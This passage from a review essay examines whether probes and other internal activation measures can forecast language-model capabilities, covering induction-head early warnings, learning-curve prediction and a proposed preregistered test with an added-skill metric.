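The AUROC doesn't show that the predictor can forecast a model's improvement. It depends only on how well the predictor ranks the questions, and hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. A predictor could therefore get a high AUROC by learning which questions are hard, even if it didn't measure how good the model was.

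One of the study's experiments suggests that this is part of what happened. Adding random noise to the model's parameters lowered its average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third of the true drop, while AUROC stayed at 0.76.

The method also needs activations from the checkpoint it evaluates, so it measures present performance and gives no direct information about a larger model that doesn't exist yet. It cut the time for an evaluation from 47 minutes to 3, which could be valuable to a developer.

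In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whole learning curves. During training, they tracked the accuracy of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. For each task, they averaged activations from prompts the model answered correctly. They predicted a left-out task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy of tasks with similar average activations.

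The predicted curves had an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, and missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.07 to 0.20. But this R² is a squared correlation, so a curve with the right shape at the wrong height can still have an R² of 1. For OLMo-2-13B, predicting from simple tasks alone raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86 but also raised the average error from 0.10 to 0.24.

These predictions fill in missing curves but give no advance warning, because they require the other tasks' accuracy at the same point in training. They also require prompts that the model can already answer. The researchers didn't compare them with predictions from loss. Their most useful result for forecasting may be behavioural. Models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, so one model's progress can help predict what another will learn next.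 The correlation fell to about 0.5 when the researchers defined learning a task as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

### Can an internal signal arrive before the ability?

The best evidence that internal measures can give advance warning of a capability comes from *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "B" followed "A" earlier, a model with this ability predicts "B" after the next "A". Induction depends on an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that brings in information from the previous token, and transformers typically develop this head first.

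Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. He recorded when the previous-token head passed a fixed strength and when induction appeared. The two times had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the time until induction appeared.

Howe also chose the warning threshold for training loss with hindsight, to make the comparison as favorable to loss as possible. Loss ranked the runs as well as the other signal did, with the same correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, while the other signal gave nearly 20 times as much notice. Correlation alone would not have revealed this difference.

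He then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. It predicted when induction would appear to within a 300-step window, whereas in the original 30 runs induction had appeared anywhere from step 5,650 to 7,400. Induction appeared within the window in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The rule assumed a fixed delay between the warning and induction, and it failed when he changed the learning rate, since halving the rate more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule, under which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, worked better and passed a separate test on five new runs.

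False alarms are harder to rule out. Howe built a language in which information about the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten models that had no chance to learn induction. The head developed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Also requiring early signs of induction in the model's output eliminated the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in that language. The most reliable rule therefore combined internal and behavioural signals.

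The previous-token head also forms before induction in larger public models. In OLMo-2, it had formed after 1 billion training tokens, when induction was still absent. But public releases usually include only one run with a given configuration, which isn't enough to test whether the head predicts differences between runs.

Howe's method also requires knowing the precursor in advance, and nobody knows it for most of the abilities that worry developers. His signal measures a specific mechanism, so its success is only weak evidence that a general probe score would work. It forecasts when an ability will appear within one training run, which is a different task from predicting what a model ten times larger will do.

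*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a similar lead in an image model. After researchers changed the training method partway through, a measure calculated from the activations departed from its normal course about 8 epochs (passes through the data) before the model's image-clustering accuracy did. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran each change only once and chose the warning thresholds afterwards. The signal also didn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones.

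*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that tracking a model's development could make new abilities less surprising. It mainly proposes finding the levels of pretraining loss at which types of abilities tend to appear. If those levels were reliable, researchers could forecast abilities from loss, and would need internal measures only when an ability appeared well before or after its usual level.

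### Where internal measures could help most

The best argument for internal measures is that a model may have much of what it needs for a task before its benchmark score improves. Forecasters can't extrapolate from scores near zero, but a probe might already detect progress on parts of the task.

The number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues, in which probes did far better than the models' own answers, provide a small example. Using the seven models' original answers to forecast their accuracy after fine-tuning would have given an average error of 34 percentage points, compared with 5 using the probes.

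This shows that probes can reveal how much capability further training might bring out. But they were poor at predicting which of the seven models would do best after fine-tuning. Probe accuracy correlated only weakly (0.28) with fine-tuned accuracy, which could easily be chance. The probes and the fine-tuned models also both learned from labelled comparisons, so their similar accuracy may partly reflect similar training.

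The strongest reason to doubt that internal measures are an independent axis is that scale drives nearly everything forecasters measure. Larger models have better probe scores, lower loss and higher benchmark scores, so any of these will appear to predict the others. In Ruan and colleagues' data, three principal components capture about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores. This leaves little for an internal measure to explain on similar tasks, though there may be more to explain on tasks unlike existing benchmarks.

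Probe scores also reach ceilings, and similarity has failed one extrapolation test on newer language models. Internal scores can be calculated in many ways, so researchers who choose one after seeing the results are likely to find one that fits them.

One practical obstacle is that outsiders can run benchmarks on closed models but can't read their activations. Developers can read them, and could publish the results of agreed probes without releasing the model. But Howe points out that frontier developers have only one run of each large model and no matching runs in which an ability couldn't develop, so they can't directly measure false alarms.

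### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could test the value of internal measures by making forecasts in advance:

1. Choose the abilities to predict. Include some on which small models still score no better than chance, and some that appear only after fine-tuning.
2. Fix every detail of the probes, including the datasets, number of labels, prompt, token, rule for choosing layers and method of scoring. Do the same for any similarity measure and its reference model. Subtract what static embeddings and untrained networks achieve.
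3. Measure several families of open models, and record each model's compute, its loss per byte on the same text and its benchmark scores.
4. Using only the smaller models, fit one forecast to compute, loss and benchmark components, and another to the same data plus the internal score.
5. Publish both sets of predictions, with error ranges, before testing models trained with at least ten times as much compute.
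6. Compare the errors on the larger models:

$$\text{added skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (y_m - \hat y_m^{\,\text{with}})^2}{\sum_m (y_m - \hat y_m^{\,\text{without}})^2}$$

Here $y_m$ is the actual performance of model $m$, and the two predictions are made with and without the internal score. Zero means the internal score didn't help, and a negative value means it made the forecast worse.

Researchers should also decide beforehand how large an improvement would matter. Reducing the typical error by 10% requires an added skill of 0.19, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.44. Detecting that effect would take roughly 40 independent models, compared with 176 in the earlier example. Researchers could train that many small models, since Kulkarni and colleagues pretrained 108 in about 3,000 GPU hours. Training that many large models would be too expensive, so much of the test would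 have to use models that developers release anyway.

To test whether internal measures give early warning of an ability, researchers would need a separate experiment with many runs of the same model. As in Howe's work, it should include runs in which the ability can't develop, and report both how early the warnings come and the rate of false alarms.

The internal score would be a useful independent axis if it improved forecasts for model families left out of the fit. If the improvement disappeared once benchmark scores were included, the probes would be a substitute for benchmarks that takes more resources to run. An improvement only within single families would still help a developer plan its next model, but it wouldn't let outsiders compare models from different developers.
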